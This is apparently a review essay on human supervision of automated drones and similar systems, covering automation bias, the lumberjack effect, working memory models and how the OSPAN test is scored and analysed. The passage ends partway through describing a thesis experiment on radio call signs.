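# Working memory capacity and human performance in supervising automation

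## What does supervising automation demand of a person?

In supervisory control, a person monitors and directs automated systems and steps in when needed, instead of operating them by hand. Drone operators, air traffic controllers, airline pilots on autopilot and nuclear power plant crews all do this work. They watch for long stretches, frequently decide whether to accept what the software proposes, and occasionally have to return abruptly to manual work. People differ widely in how well they cope, especially when the workload is heavy or the automation is wrong. One proposed explanation is working memory capacity, which is how much information a person can keep available while processing other information. Psychologists usually measure it with the operation span task (OSPAN), in which people remember letters or words while checking simple arithmetic.

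In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) warned the US Air Force that jobs built around automation might require aptitudes that its entry-level tests do not measure. They also distinguished supervision from teaming, which requires shared goals and shared knowledge. A person who only oversees a system or assigns it tasks is not its teammate, though a teammate may still have a lot of supervising to do.

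### A few minutes at the console

A hypothetical operator supervises four drones over a stretch of coast. Software flies them, checks for conflicts between their paths and recommends which drone to send where. The operator's duties come from real systems and published simulations.

Supervising automation starts with monitoring. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, a simulation study of one person running several uncrewed aircraft, lists the main duties as watching the health of the vehicles, analysing sensor data and deciding where each drone goes next. Participants found three drones manageable and more than six hard. The number of vehicles, targets or messages makes up the task load, which is the demand set by the situation. Workload is the effort or strain a person experiences under that load, so two operators with the same six drones can report different workloads.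 Task load can also grow faster than the fleet. Health checks increase in proportion to the number of drones, but every pair of drones is a possible conflict, and the number of pairs rises from three to fifteen when the fleet grows from three drones to six.

Drone 2's battery now reads a little low, but not low enough to act on, so the operator decides to look again in two minutes and turns to something else. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory", and it was a weak point in older drone systems. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes operators who had to compare health readings with a manufacturer's checklist repeatedly while flying the mission. The researchers tried a display with orange and red fault indicators instead. A coloured warning reduces how much the operator has to remember, so the memory a job requires depends partly on how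 the screen is designed.

Then a new search area comes in, and the software recommends a drone for it. This part of the scene follows an experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their 193 participants, none of them experts, each chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 120 missions. A decision aid called the Recommender listed its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the participant had 60 seconds to choose. To check the advice, the participant had to compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could detect them, weight these factors for the mission (20, 40 and 40 percent, for instance), and correct the figures for storms and other hazards on each route. If a storm adds 14 minutes to one journey and the aid adds only 10, Plan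 A may be the wrong choice, or it may still be the right one despite the error.

Automation reliability is the share of cases in which the automation acts or advises correctly. Gegoff and colleagues set it at 65% for half of their participants and 90% for the rest. They counted a case as correct only if both the plan and the information behind it were right, so an aid rated 65% reliable could pick the right vehicle in more than 65% of cases.

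Automation bias is following automated advice without adequate checking, including when the advice is wrong. For example, an operator might accept a sensible-looking plan without checking it properly because the aid has been right all morning. Complacency is a failure to monitor a system that has been reliable, and it can happen even when there is no advice to follow. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces both to excessive trust. That seems a little unfair to the operator, because checking takes time and some theorists, as Gegoff and colleagues note, regard it as adaptive to check a historically reliable aid less often. But less checking makes the aid's rare errors easier to miss. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes this as the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes,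 the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

The Recommender experiment only partly supports the conundrum. When the display explained in detail how the aid had reached its scores, participants with the 65% reliable aid correctly rejected 76% of bad plans, compared with 65% for those with the 90% reliable aid. With a less detailed display, reliability made no detectable difference to how many bad plans people rejected, but those with the less reliable aid were worse at accepting correct plans and at judging the information behind them. Researchers call the rejection of correct advice "disuse", and an operator who distrusts everything is prone to it.

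While the operator weighs Plan A, drones 1 and 4 are converging at the same altitude, and the conflict detector gives no alert. This is an automation miss, a failure to flag or handle a real event. An automation false alarm flags an event that is not there. A false alarm wastes time, but it directs the operator to a place on the map where the alert is easy to check. A miss comes with no prompt, so the operator will catch it only by keeping an independent picture of the airspace. That picture is called situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Slides from NASA illustrate its loss with a China Airlines jet that went into a barrel roll after a failure to monitor engine thrust.

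Our operator does notice, and sends drone 4 higher by hand. Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately a person does the task by hand after the automation fails to do it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured speed and accuracy in a simulated air traffic task with 204 students. Over three half-hour scenarios, the automation responded correctly to 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. It missed the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

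### The lumberjack effect

Success at that last step may depend on the degree of automation beforehand, meaning how much of the work the automation was doing. Researchers commonly divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher when the automation reaches a later stage or has more authority within a stage. Software that highlights converging drones therefore has a lower degree of automation than software that reroutes them without being asked.

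More automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The finding comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by outcome, then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when people had to return to manual control. Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation rose, though less strongly (−0.24 and −0.29), and results conflicted across studies.

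The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six studies that covered this change, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The second average calls for some caution, since only two of the six studies seem to have contributed to it. A plausible explanation for the trade-off is that people remember what they have generated themselves better than what they have received, so an operator who chooses the actions keeps a more current understanding of the situation. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a route-planning experiment that fits this explanation. Participants performed better when the software proposed the path, but their situation awareness was lower than when they determined it themselves.

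Griffiths and colleagues gave half of their students automation that resolved aircraft conflicts by itself. For the other half, the automation only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether they would come too close. When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it, but they resolved about as many. In both groups, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average. With the groups combined, they were less likely to catch it by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point on a ten-point workload scale. This result fits poorly with the common view that high automation hurts performance by leaving people with too little to do.

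Nearly all of this evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks, and the strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect came from a study of professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran licensed nuclear operating crews through realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance when automation failed did not appear.

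Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the originators of the lumberjack effect, were unconvinced by the nuclear study. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they objected that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The study had only eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. And the operators' own ratings of how far automation took them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

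The point about the valve is strong, because an aid that helps people manage faults and does not itself break ought to help. But the objection only removes a piece of contrary evidence, without adding positive evidence from experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work is an open issue. Part of the disagreement is also about definitions. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined "automation failure" too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others, which leaves it unclear what a fair test would look like. The effect is a reasonable expectation for novices in laboratory tasks, but closer to a conjecture for a licensed crew.

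### Working memory

The operator in the scene had to remember a battery reading while doing arithmetic about a storm. The best-known account of how people do this is the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. Psychologists already knew that people can hold only a short list of items for a few seconds, and Baddeley and Hitch asked what this short-term store was for. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recount in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that the pair had people reason, understand prose or learn word lists while holding irrelevant material in the store. A full load interfered moderately with these tasks, and a load well below people's memory span interfered little or not at all. The interference from a full load would have been severe if the tasks relied on the store alone, so something else had to be involved.

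They called the extra component the central executive, a limited resource that directs attention and controls other processes. Two stores support it. The phonological loop holds speech-based information, which fades quickly unless the person silently repeats it. The visuospatial sketchpad holds what things look like and where they are. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes a later addition, the episodic buffer, which combines information from several sources and makes it available to conscious awareness. In the drone scene, the operator might hold "look at 2 again" in the loop and the layout of the map in the sketchpad, while the buffer would combine a vehicle, its position and its weak battery into one thing the operator can think about.

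In later versions of the model, memories in the loop need not decay with time, and the central executive only controls attention, with no storage of its own. The change to the central executive matters for any test of capacity, because a person might score well more through good control of attention than through ample storage.

### Three ways capacity could matter

The model describes components that everyone has, whereas working memory capacity measures how people differ, so the model alone doesn't show that capacity matters for supervising drones. Research on pilots suggests that it might. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that working memory was among the four abilities most strongly associated with flight performance, with correlations of very roughly 0.35 to 0.4. But flying is a different job from supervising, and a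 correlation doesn't show whether capacity helps or how, so what follows are hypotheses.

Working memory capacity might help an operator keep track of several vehicles at once. In classic laboratory tests, people can remember about four coloured shapes. Six drones, each with a position, a task and a fuel level, give an operator much more to remember. Hitch and colleagues report that when people prioritize one item, they remember it better and the others worse, with the total unchanged. An operator who concentrates on one troubled drone may likewise remember less about the others. If capacity helps in this way, the advantage of high-capacity people should grow as vehicles are added and shrink when the display keeps the relevant facts in view.

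Working memory capacity may also help people compare advice with raw data. To catch the Recommender's storm error, a person has to keep the aid's figure in mind while working out the correct one, then include the difference in a weighted comparison of two vehicles. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the more detailed display showed these adjustments outright. People using it made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 with the plainer display, and reported lower workload. These results are consistent with the detailed display reducing how much people had to remember, but it might only have saved them some searching, and the experiment did not measure working memory capacity. Capacity could help in this way only if people check the advice.

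The last route is resuming a task after an interruption. The operator who turned from the battery to Plan A has to come back to the battery. In experiments by Hitch and colleagues, counting backwards damaged memory for every item in a series except the most recent, so an interruption plausibly puts whatever was in mind before it at risk. Designers have built aids for this problem. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes one that replays recent events to a returning drone operator and another that marks them on a timeline. People with more capacity might need such help less. Taking over from failed automation seems similar, but unlike an interrupted operator, the person taking over may never have known the state of the task. That difference could matter a great deal, because greater memory capacity cannot preserve information the person never took in.

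## How do OSPAN and similar tests measure working memory capacity?

Repeating a string of digits mostly tests storage, but supervising drones requires storing some things while working on others. Psychologists imitate this with complex span tasks, in which items to remember alternate with a distracting processing task. At the end, the person recalls the items in order. According to *Validating an Online Portuguese Battery to Measure Working Memory Capacity*, researchers use complex span tasks more than any other method of measuring working memory capacity. OSPAN is the best known of these tasks.

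OSPAN grew out of a reading test. In 1980 Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter had people process sentences while remembering a word from each, and the scores correlated with reading comprehension. The test might have predicted comprehension only because it involved reading. Richmond (2021) recounts how Marilyn Turner and Randall Engle replaced the sentences with arithmetic in 1989 and found that their operation span task predicted reading comprehension too. This result matters here because there is little reason to expect a test using letters and sums to predict how well people supervise drones unless it measures something fairly general.

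Nash Unsworth and colleagues automated OSPAN in 2005. People now take it with a mouse and very little help from an experimenter, and the program calculates the score. *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks* (Draheim, Pak and colleagues, 2022) reports that by August 2021, other researchers had cited the automated version more than 2,000 times and translated complex span tasks into more than 15 languages. Engle, whose laboratory distributes the tests, co-wrote the paper. Some of that popularity surely comes from convenience, so it doesn't show that the test is the best available measure.

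### A trial, step by step

The test begins with three practice phases: letters alone, arithmetic alone, then both together. The arithmetic practice is used to set each person's time limit. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (Kumle, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version, in which the limit is the person's average response time in practice plus 2.5 standard deviations. Someone who averages 3 seconds per problem, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, gets 5 seconds.

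Then the real test starts. The person sees a problem, such as (3 × 4) − 5 = 7, which is true, and judges it true or false. The letter K then appears briefly. The next problem is (8 ÷ 2) + 1 = 6, which is false, and the letter R follows it. The letter S follows a third problem. The screen then shows twelve letters, and the person clicks K, R and S in that order.

The arithmetic is there to stop people from silently repeating the letters. Without it, a good score might mean only that someone had rehearsed well. The time limit serves the same purpose, since people could otherwise solve the problem and then rehearse before answering.

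Each set contains three to seven letters. The sets come in random order, so participants don't know how many letters are coming. There are three sets of each size, for a total of 15 sets, 75 problems and 75 letters. Kumle and colleagues' participants took 10 to 15 minutes to complete the test. Kim, Wittenberg and Nam (2017), in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Executive Function*, put the time at about 20 minutes.

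### Turning recall into a score

Absolute scoring counts letters only from sets that the person recalled perfectly, while partial scoring counts every letter recalled in its correct position, even if the person got other letters in the set wrong. For example, suppose Ana and Ben each complete one set of each size.

| Letters in the set | Ana: letters in the correct position | Ben: letters in the correct position |
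|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 |
| **Absolute score** | **12** | **7** |
| **Partial score** | **15** | **21** |

Ana recalled the sets of three, four and five perfectly, so her absolute score is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. Partial scoring adds the three letters she placed correctly in the longer sets, for a total of 15. Ben recalled only the two shortest sets perfectly, so his absolute score is lower than Ana's, at 7, but his partial score is higher, at 21.

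Partial scoring seems the better choice. Ben placed five letters out of six, but absolute scoring gives him the same credit as if he had recalled nothing. Absolute scoring discards most of the information in the long sets, the sets that separate able people from one another. Draheim and colleagues describe partial scoring as common practice, but a reader still can't interpret an average OSPAN score of 40 without knowing which method produced it.

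Partial scoring also has a flaw, because one omitted letter can put every later letter in the wrong position. Suppose the letters were F, K, P, R, T, Y and the person forgets the K and clicks F, P, R, T, Y, leaving no gap. They remembered five letters in the right order but get only one point, for the F. Kumle and colleagues avoided this with an edit distance score, which is based on the number of changes needed to turn the person's answer into the right one. In this example, the only change needed is inserting the K.

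### The arithmetic rule

A person could cheat by guessing at the arithmetic and rehearsing the letters. Test-takers are therefore told to keep their arithmetic accuracy at 85% or above, and the program displays their running accuracy in a corner of the screen. Many researchers also discard the scores of anyone who finishes below 85%, which allows up to 11 errors in 75 problems. Some use a cutoff of 80%, which allows up to 15.

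People can fail without cheating. Someone with low capacity may get the sums wrong because the letters overload their memory, and the researchers presumably wanted to include such people. Others are just bad at arithmetic. Excluding everyone who fails probably removes more people from the bottom of the capacity range than from the top, and a narrower range makes correlations smaller. If the true correlation between capacity and some measure of performance is 0.30, and exclusions reduce the spread of capacity scores by a fifth, researchers should expect to find a correlation of about 0.24.

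The effect of excluding people for low processing accuracy varies from study to study. Kim and colleagues used the 85% criterion and still included all 20 participants in their analysis. Kumle and colleagues told people to aim for 85% but removed scores only when processing accuracy was below chance. No OSPAN scores were removed under this much more lenient criterion. A study that excludes many people should report its results with and without them.

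### Reliability

A test has high internal consistency if its different parts rank people similarly, and high test-retest reliability if people keep their rank from one day to another. The automated OSPAN initially had respectable scores of 0.78 for internal consistency and 0.83 for test-retest reliability, where 1 would be perfect. Internal consistency was lower among the 100 people whom Kumle and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70 across OSPAN and two related tasks. Reliability depends partly on who takes the test, because random error changes the ranking more when people's abilities are close together. The difference in scoring method may also have contributed.

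Unreliable scores weaken every correlation they enter. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose the true correlation between capacity and supervisory performance is 0.40, and the performance measure has a reliability of 0.70. A capacity test with a reliability of 0.78 would then yield an observed correlation of about 0.30, while one with a reliability of 0.56 would yield 0.25. Both a weak relationship and noisy measurement can therefore explain weak results in this field.

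Practice is a separate problem. Fiss and Klein (1999), in *The reliability and stability of the Turner and Engle working memory task*, gave the original task to 33 students three times, with gaps of three weeks and then six to seven weeks, using equivalent materials. Equivalent materials stop people from learning the particular items, but not from learning how to take the test, for example by grouping letters into threes. If everyone gained five points on the second attempt, the test-retest correlation would be 1, even though someone retaking the test would now outscore a slightly better newcomer. This is a nuisance in research, and it becomes unfair when something important depends on the score.

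OSPAN also discriminates less well among people of higher ability. Draheim and colleagues note that it tends to predict less than spatial tests do in this group, and that adding larger sets may help. The likely reason is a ceiling effect. When the longest set has seven letters, a person who can remember seven and a person who could remember nine will both do very well. This is a drawback for studying supervisory control, since pilots and air traffic controllers have already passed demanding selection.

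Researchers who are short of time can give only part of OSPAN. One block, a third of the full test, contains one set of each size. *Connecting working and long-term memory* used only the first block because a programming error had given some of the 239 students in the analysis wrong feedback after that block. To justify this, the paper cited Foster and colleagues, who had compared the first blocks of OSPAN and symmetry span, a spatial version, with a full battery of three tasks. The two short blocks explained 78.5% as much of the variance in fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) as the full battery did. Because variance explained is the square of a correlation, the correlation was only about 11% lower.

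Shortening OSPAN makes it less reliable. By the usual formula for shortened tests, cutting it to one block should reduce its internal consistency from 0.78 to about 0.54, and the researchers reported 0.63 for their single-block testing. Scores with that reliability may be tolerable for comparing the averages of large groups, but they are a poor basis for judging any one person.

### Other tests under the same name

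OSPAN is only one of many tests that researchers describe as measuring working memory capacity. Four others come up often.

| Test | What the person remembers | What else the person does |
|---|---|---|
| OSPAN | Letters, in sets of 3 to 7 | Judges whether arithmetic is correct |
| Symmetry span | Locations of red squares in a grid, in sets of 2 to 5 | Judges whether a pattern is symmetrical |
| Rotation span | Long and short arrows pointing in different directions, in sets of 2 to 5 | Judges whether a rotated letter is mirror-reversed |
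| Running span | The last few items of a list | Keeps replacing old items with new ones |
| N-back | The item shown *n* steps earlier | Decides, for every new item, whether it matches |

Symmetry span and rotation span are complex span tasks like OSPAN, but they use spatial material. They might suit drone supervision better, since much of that work happens on a map. Among Kumle and colleagues' participants, the three tasks correlated with one another at between 0.43 and 0.60, so any two of them shared between 18% and 36% of their variance (the square of the correlation). The tasks overlap, but many people will do well on one and only moderately on another.

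In a running span test, the person sees a series of items, such as digits, and reports the last three in order, so each new item makes an old one irrelevant. There is no separate processing task. Broadway and Engle (2010) varied the basic features of this older short-term memory test to find out which processes connect it to fluid intelligence. Draheim and colleagues report that running span correlates strongly with complex span tasks and improves the prediction of fluid intelligence beyond complex span scores alone.

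That result raises doubts about how much the distracting task in OSPAN contributes. *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data* cites studies in which simple span (plain lists, no distraction) and complex span measured the same underlying ability and predicted fluid intelligence equally well. This held particularly when researchers let people attempt every list instead of stopping after failures, and used all the lists in the score. So complex span may have seemed better partly because researchers stopped simple span tests early or left some lists out of the score. The dispute over whether span tests measure storage or control of attention is far from settled.

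Neuroscientists also widely use a test called n-back. In the 2-back version, a person watches a series of letters and presses a button whenever the current letter matches the one two places earlier, so after G, K, G the person should press. Draheim and colleagues report that n-back correlates only weakly with complex span tasks and does not group with them statistically, so it would be a mistake to treat an n-back result as equivalent to an OSPAN result, even if both are described as results about working memory. One plausible reason for the weak correlation is that n-back requires people to recognize an item, while OSPAN requires them to produce a whole sequence. Kim and colleagues sensibly used OSPAN to classify their participants by capacity and n-back to make the experimental task harder or easier.

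### Several tasks are better than one

Every task measures something besides working memory capacity. An OSPAN score partly reflects skill at arithmetic, and a rotation span score partly reflects skill at mentally rotating shapes. Averaging scores from several tasks helps because the effects of these other skills differ between tasks and tend to cancel out, so the average better reflects what the tasks have in common.

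To combine scores from several tests, researchers first convert each score to a z-score, which is the person's distance from the group average in standard deviations. This keeps a test with 75 points from counting more than a test with 42. They then average the z-scores, as Kumle and colleagues did with OSPAN, rotation span and symmetry span. If three tasks correlate with one another at 0.50, which is typical of the figures above, and a single shared ability accounts for those correlations, then each task alone correlates with that ability at about 0.71, and the average of all three does so at about 0.87.

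However, a composite's quality depends on which tasks it includes. Adding n-back to three complex span tasks could make it worse, because n-back overlaps so little with them. A composite might also predict performance in a particular job less well than a single test that resembles the job. An operator who handles spoken messages all day could depend especially on memory for verbal material, and averaging in two spatial tests would make the score a weaker measure of that memory.

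### The problem with high and low groups

Many researchers measure capacity precisely and then reduce the scores to two groups, "high" and "low", most simply by splitting the sample at the median. Someone just above the median is then treated as identical to the best performer and different from a person one point lower, even though that one point may be only measurement error. If OSPAN scores have a standard deviation of 12 and a reliability of 0.83, the typical error in a single score is about 5 points, so many people near the middle would switch groups if they took the test again.

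A median split makes real relationships look smaller. A correlation of 0.30 becomes about 0.24 when both variables follow a bell curve, and the loss of precision is similar to discarding more than a third of the participants. This is a serious problem for small studies. Kim and colleagues had 20 participants to categorize, so even two equal groups would have had only ten people each.

Comparing extreme groups instead makes correlations look larger. Unsworth and Engle (2005) describe the usual method of screening people with a test such as OSPAN and inviting back only the top and bottom quarters. The same true correlation of 0.30 then appears as roughly 0.37, because people with middling scores are excluded. The effect looks even larger when expressed as a difference in averages, because the top quarter would outperform the bottom quarter by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

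Comparing only the highest and lowest scorers is an efficient way to find out whether capacity matters, but the result is misleading as an estimate of the effect's size in an ordinary workforce, where half the people belong to neither group. The comparison also can't show whether more capacity helps steadily across the whole range or only below some minimum, because the results would look much the same either way. Keeping every participant and using the full range of scores avoids these problems, and with modern software it's no harder.

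### What people can remember and what they choose to remember

In OSPAN, the letters disappear, so people have to remember them. At a drone console, the battery reading usually stays on the screen, so an operator who forgets it can look again. Two studies published in August 2026 addressed the separate question of whether people with high working memory capacity use that capacity when they can look again instead.

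Kumle and colleagues pooled data from 220 people who copied a model display of eight objects in virtual reality. Participants could look back at the model as often as they liked. To copy an object, they had to remember which one to pick up and where to place it. The researchers counted how many correct pick-ups and placements each person made between looks at the model. People relied on memory more when looking back required turning 90 degrees than when the model was directly above the workspace.

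People were also consistent in how much they relied on memory. Those who relied heavily on it when looking was easy tended to do so when looking was harder (a rank correlation of 0.73), and the habits of the thirty people who came back about a week later had changed little. People who relied more on memory also tended to finish faster.

Of the 220 people, 100 also took OSPAN, rotation span and symmetry span. Higher scorers relied somewhat more on memory, but capacity scores accounted for only about 6% of the differences in how much people relied on it. Adding a set of attention tests raised the figure to about 8%. Unreliable capacity tests can't fully explain the weak relationship, because correcting for them would raise the 6% only to about 9%. Kumle and colleagues point out that people may remember something well and check it anyway. Some may care more than others about avoiding errors.

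Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, got a stranger result. Their participants copied six tilted bars on an ordinary computer screen, moving a cursor back to the model whenever they wanted another look. The researchers measured capacity by change detection instead of OSPAN. People saw six bars for a fifth of a second and then judged whether a second display was the same. The capacity estimate is

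K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate),

where N is the number of bars. Someone who notices 70% of changes and reports a change on 20% of the trials without one has a K of 6 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 3.

In the first experiment, with 60 people and no time limit, people placed only about one and a half bars per look, and this number had no detectable relationship to their working memory capacity. People remembered more when the cursor had to travel further, but those with higher capacity still showed no advantage. These results need not contradict Kumle and colleagues, because 60 people are too few to reliably detect a correlation as small as theirs.

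The second experiment is harder to reconcile with theirs. Another 60 people had 30 seconds for a task that had previously taken about 40, and those with higher capacity now used less memory per look. The correlations were −0.31 when looking back was easy and −0.50 when it took longer. Higher-capacity people were also more consistent, and more likely to place exactly one bar each time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these people are better at keeping to a strategy once they find one that works, and that their lower average is a by-product. They call this speculative, since they didn't measure strategies directly. The two teams also used different tasks and capacity tests, so it's hard to tell which difference reversed the result.

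A high OSPAN score is weak evidence of how an operator will supervise six drones. One high scorer may keep all six fuel levels in mind, while another may recheck each level before every decision. The second operator will be slower but will notice a changed reading sooner.

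## Does higher working memory capacity help when task load rises?

Suppose that people with high OSPAN scores supervise drones better than people with low scores. Their advantage might be the same with two drones as with eight, or it might grow as the number of drones increases. The second pattern is called moderation, a statistical interaction in which one variable changes the size of another variable's effect. An employer would care which pattern is real, because an advantage that appears only under heavy load would be valuable mainly on busy shifts.

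Theory supports conflicting predictions about whether working memory capacity matters more as task load rises. Drews and Musters (2015), in *Individual differences in interrupted task performance*, cite work by Unsworth and Engle in which high and low scorers differed on a difficult task that needed deliberate control, but not on automatic ones. If a heavier load makes routine supervision require deliberate control, the gap should widen. But Amaddio (2015), in *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)*, describes an experiment by Michael Kane and Randall Engle with nearly the opposite result. When old information interfered with new, low scorers suffered more than high scorers under a light load, but both groups suffered equally under a heavy one. Perhaps high scorers use attention to resist interference, so they have more to lose when something else takes that attention away.

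### The George Mason drone research

Raja Parasuraman's group at George Mason University studied people who each supervised several drones over a network. In 2010 Ewart de Visser, Tyler Shaw, Amira Mohamed-Ameen and Parasuraman presented a conference paper subtitled *Individual Differences in Working Memory Count*. Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues (2014) followed with a longer analysis, *Statistical Modelling Of Networked Human-Automation Performance Using Working Memory Capacity*.

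In a networked system, the operator depends partly on messages from other people and machines. Ahmed and colleagues found that task load and message quality both affected performance, and that these effects were "modulated by individual differences in working memory". That wording implies an interaction but does not specify its direction or size. Operators with higher capacity might have lost less performance as the load rose. They might also have gained more from good messages, since a useful message helps only someone who can fit it in with everything else. Or they might have gained less because they were already coping with bad messages.

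The two papers probably describe the same participants, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent findings. The 2010 paper's four authors are all among the 2014 paper's six, and the later paper's contribution is to compare statistical methods on experimental data. McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), from the same circle of researchers, also studied two-person teams in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*.

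### A regression with an interaction

The simplest of the three methods that Ahmed and colleagues compared was linear regression. A basic regression for the question of load and capacity is

performance = b₀ + b₁L + b₂W + b₃(W × L) + error,

where L is 0 for low task load and 1 for high, and W is the person's working memory capacity as a z-score. The last coefficient, b₃, is the one that measures moderation.

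In this invented example, performance is the percentage of targets that the operator deals with correctly, and the coefficients are b₀ = 80, b₁ = −15, b₂ = 2 and b₃ = 4. A person of average capacity scores 80 at low load (b₀) and loses 15 points at high load (b₁). Each additional standard deviation of capacity adds 2 points at low load (b₂) and 6 at high load (b₂ + b₃). Someone one standard deviation below average in capacity would score 80 − 15 − 2 − 4 = 59 at high load. The table compares this example with one in which only b₃ is different, at zero.

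| Invented example | Low load | High load | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorer, b₃ = 4 | 78 | 59 | 19 |
| High scorer, b₃ = 4 | 82 | 71 | 11 |
| Low scorer, b₃ = 0 | 78 | 63 | 15 |
| High scorer, b₃ = 0 | 82 | 67 | 15 |

As task load rises, the high scorer stays 4 points ahead if b₃ is zero, but the lead grows from 4 points to 12 if b₃ is 4.

The other coefficients are easy to misread when a model contains an interaction. In this example, b₂ is the effect of capacity at low load only. If a researcher codes the two loads as −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, b₂ becomes the effect halfway between them and doubles to 4, although every prediction stays the same. Similarly, if the researcher uses raw OSPAN scores (mean 40, standard deviation 12) instead of z-scores, b₁ becomes the effect of load on a hypothetical person who scores zero, and the apparent drop in performance grows from 15 points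 to 28. The test of whether capacity protects people from load is therefore b₃, and claims about the "main effect" of either variable are mostly irrelevant to that question.

The model can include message quality in the same way, with its own coefficient and interaction with capacity. A fuller model would also include a three-way interaction among capacity, load and message quality, in case capacity matters most when the load is heavy and the messages are poor. Estimating that interaction well takes many more participants than estimating a simple correlation.

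Linear regression is also less reliable for loads that nobody has tested. In the invented example, the low scorer loses 19 points for each step up in load, so the model predicts a score of −17% after five steps. Ahmed and colleagues recommend linear models for predictions close to the experimental conditions, which seems right.

### Predicting new conditions and reasoning backwards

For conditions further away, Ahmed and colleagues recommend a Gaussian process. This method doesn't require the relationship to be a straight line. It predicts an untested case from the tested ones, with the most weight on those that most resemble it in load, message quality and capacity. In a common version, the correlation between two cases is

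exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the cases and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the resemblance fades.

Suppose a researcher expects scores of about 70, with a standard deviation of 10, before seeing any data, and then measures a score of exactly 80 under one set of conditions. At a distance of ℓ from those conditions, the correlation is 0.61, so the prediction is about 76 with a standard deviation of 8. At 3ℓ, the correlation is only 0.01, so the prediction returns to 70 and the standard deviation to 10.

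This is safer than a regression line that predicts values below zero, and it explains why Ahmed and colleagues call such predictions robust. But robust predictions can be nearly uninformative. A team designing a station for twelve drones, with data only on small fleets, would mostly learn from this kind of model that it should run tests with twelve drones.

The third method, a Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Arrows might run from capacity, task load and message quality to performance. The network can predict performance from the other three variables. It can also infer an operator's likely capacity, or an unknown load, from performance. Ahmed and colleagues list this inverse reasoning as its special use.

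Imagine, with invented numbers again, that half of a squadron's operators have high capacity. Under heavy load, these operators do well in 60% of sessions, and the others do well in 35%. After watching an unknown operator do well once, an observer should raise the probability of high capacity from 50% to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.35) = 63%.

Three good sessions in a row raise the probability to 83%. If the load is light and the two groups do well in 90% and 85% of sessions, three good sessions raise it only to 54%. Performance is informative about capacity only where capacity affects performance, so this inference depends on the interaction being real and on someone having watched the operator under a load where capacity matters.

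The 83% figure also depends on the sessions being independent once capacity is known, which they probably aren't. An operator may do well in three sessions because of experience or good sleep, and a network that leaves those factors out will attribute the success to working memory capacity.

Ahmed and colleagues assign each method a different purpose and do not say which is best. A demanding comparison would fit each model to data from some operators and test its predictions on other operators. Leaving out individual trials is an easier test, because the model can be fitted to a person's habits using their remaining trials.

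### Five call signs or seven

Amaddio's master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology examined a narrower task. The Air Force was considering having one pilot ferry several drones between an airbase and the battlefield. The pilot would have to recognize radio calls for every drone in the group and ignore calls for other pilots' drones.

Twenty-one volunteers, most of them graduate engineering students, listened to 100 radio calls in each of four eight-minute trials. A typical call was "Ready Charlie go to blue one now." A participant responsible for Charlie found the square "blue one" on a grid and typed the number printed there. Participants typed zero if the call was to a call sign they weren't responsible for. Each participant was responsible for five of the thirteen call signs in two trials and seven in the other two. Half the trials also included twenty calls to call signs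 the participant had just stopped being responsible for, to see whether the old call signs interfered with the new ones.

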